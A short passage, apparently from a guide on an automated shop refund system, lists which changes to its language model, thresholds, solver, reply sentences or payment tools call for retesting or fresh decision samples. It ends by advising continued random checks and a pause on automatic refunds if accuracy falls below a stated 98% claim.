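| The policy or formal rule | Approve the rule, rerun the test cases and check a new sample of decisions |
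| The language model, prompt or extraction settings | Check a new sample of decisions |
| A threshold or the number of retries | Check a new sample, because different replies now pass |
| The solver or certificate checker | Rerun the test cases, and recheck old certificates if the previous version had a soundness bug |
| The reply sentences | Have a person read the sentence for every possible result |
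| The payment tool or database fields | Test the monitor again, including with missing data and simultaneous requests |
| The products or kinds of customer | Check a separate sample from the new group |

A change in how customers write may not appear in any list of software versions. The shop should therefore keep checking a random sample of decisions even when it has changed nothing, and stop automatic refunds if the results no longer support the 98% claim.
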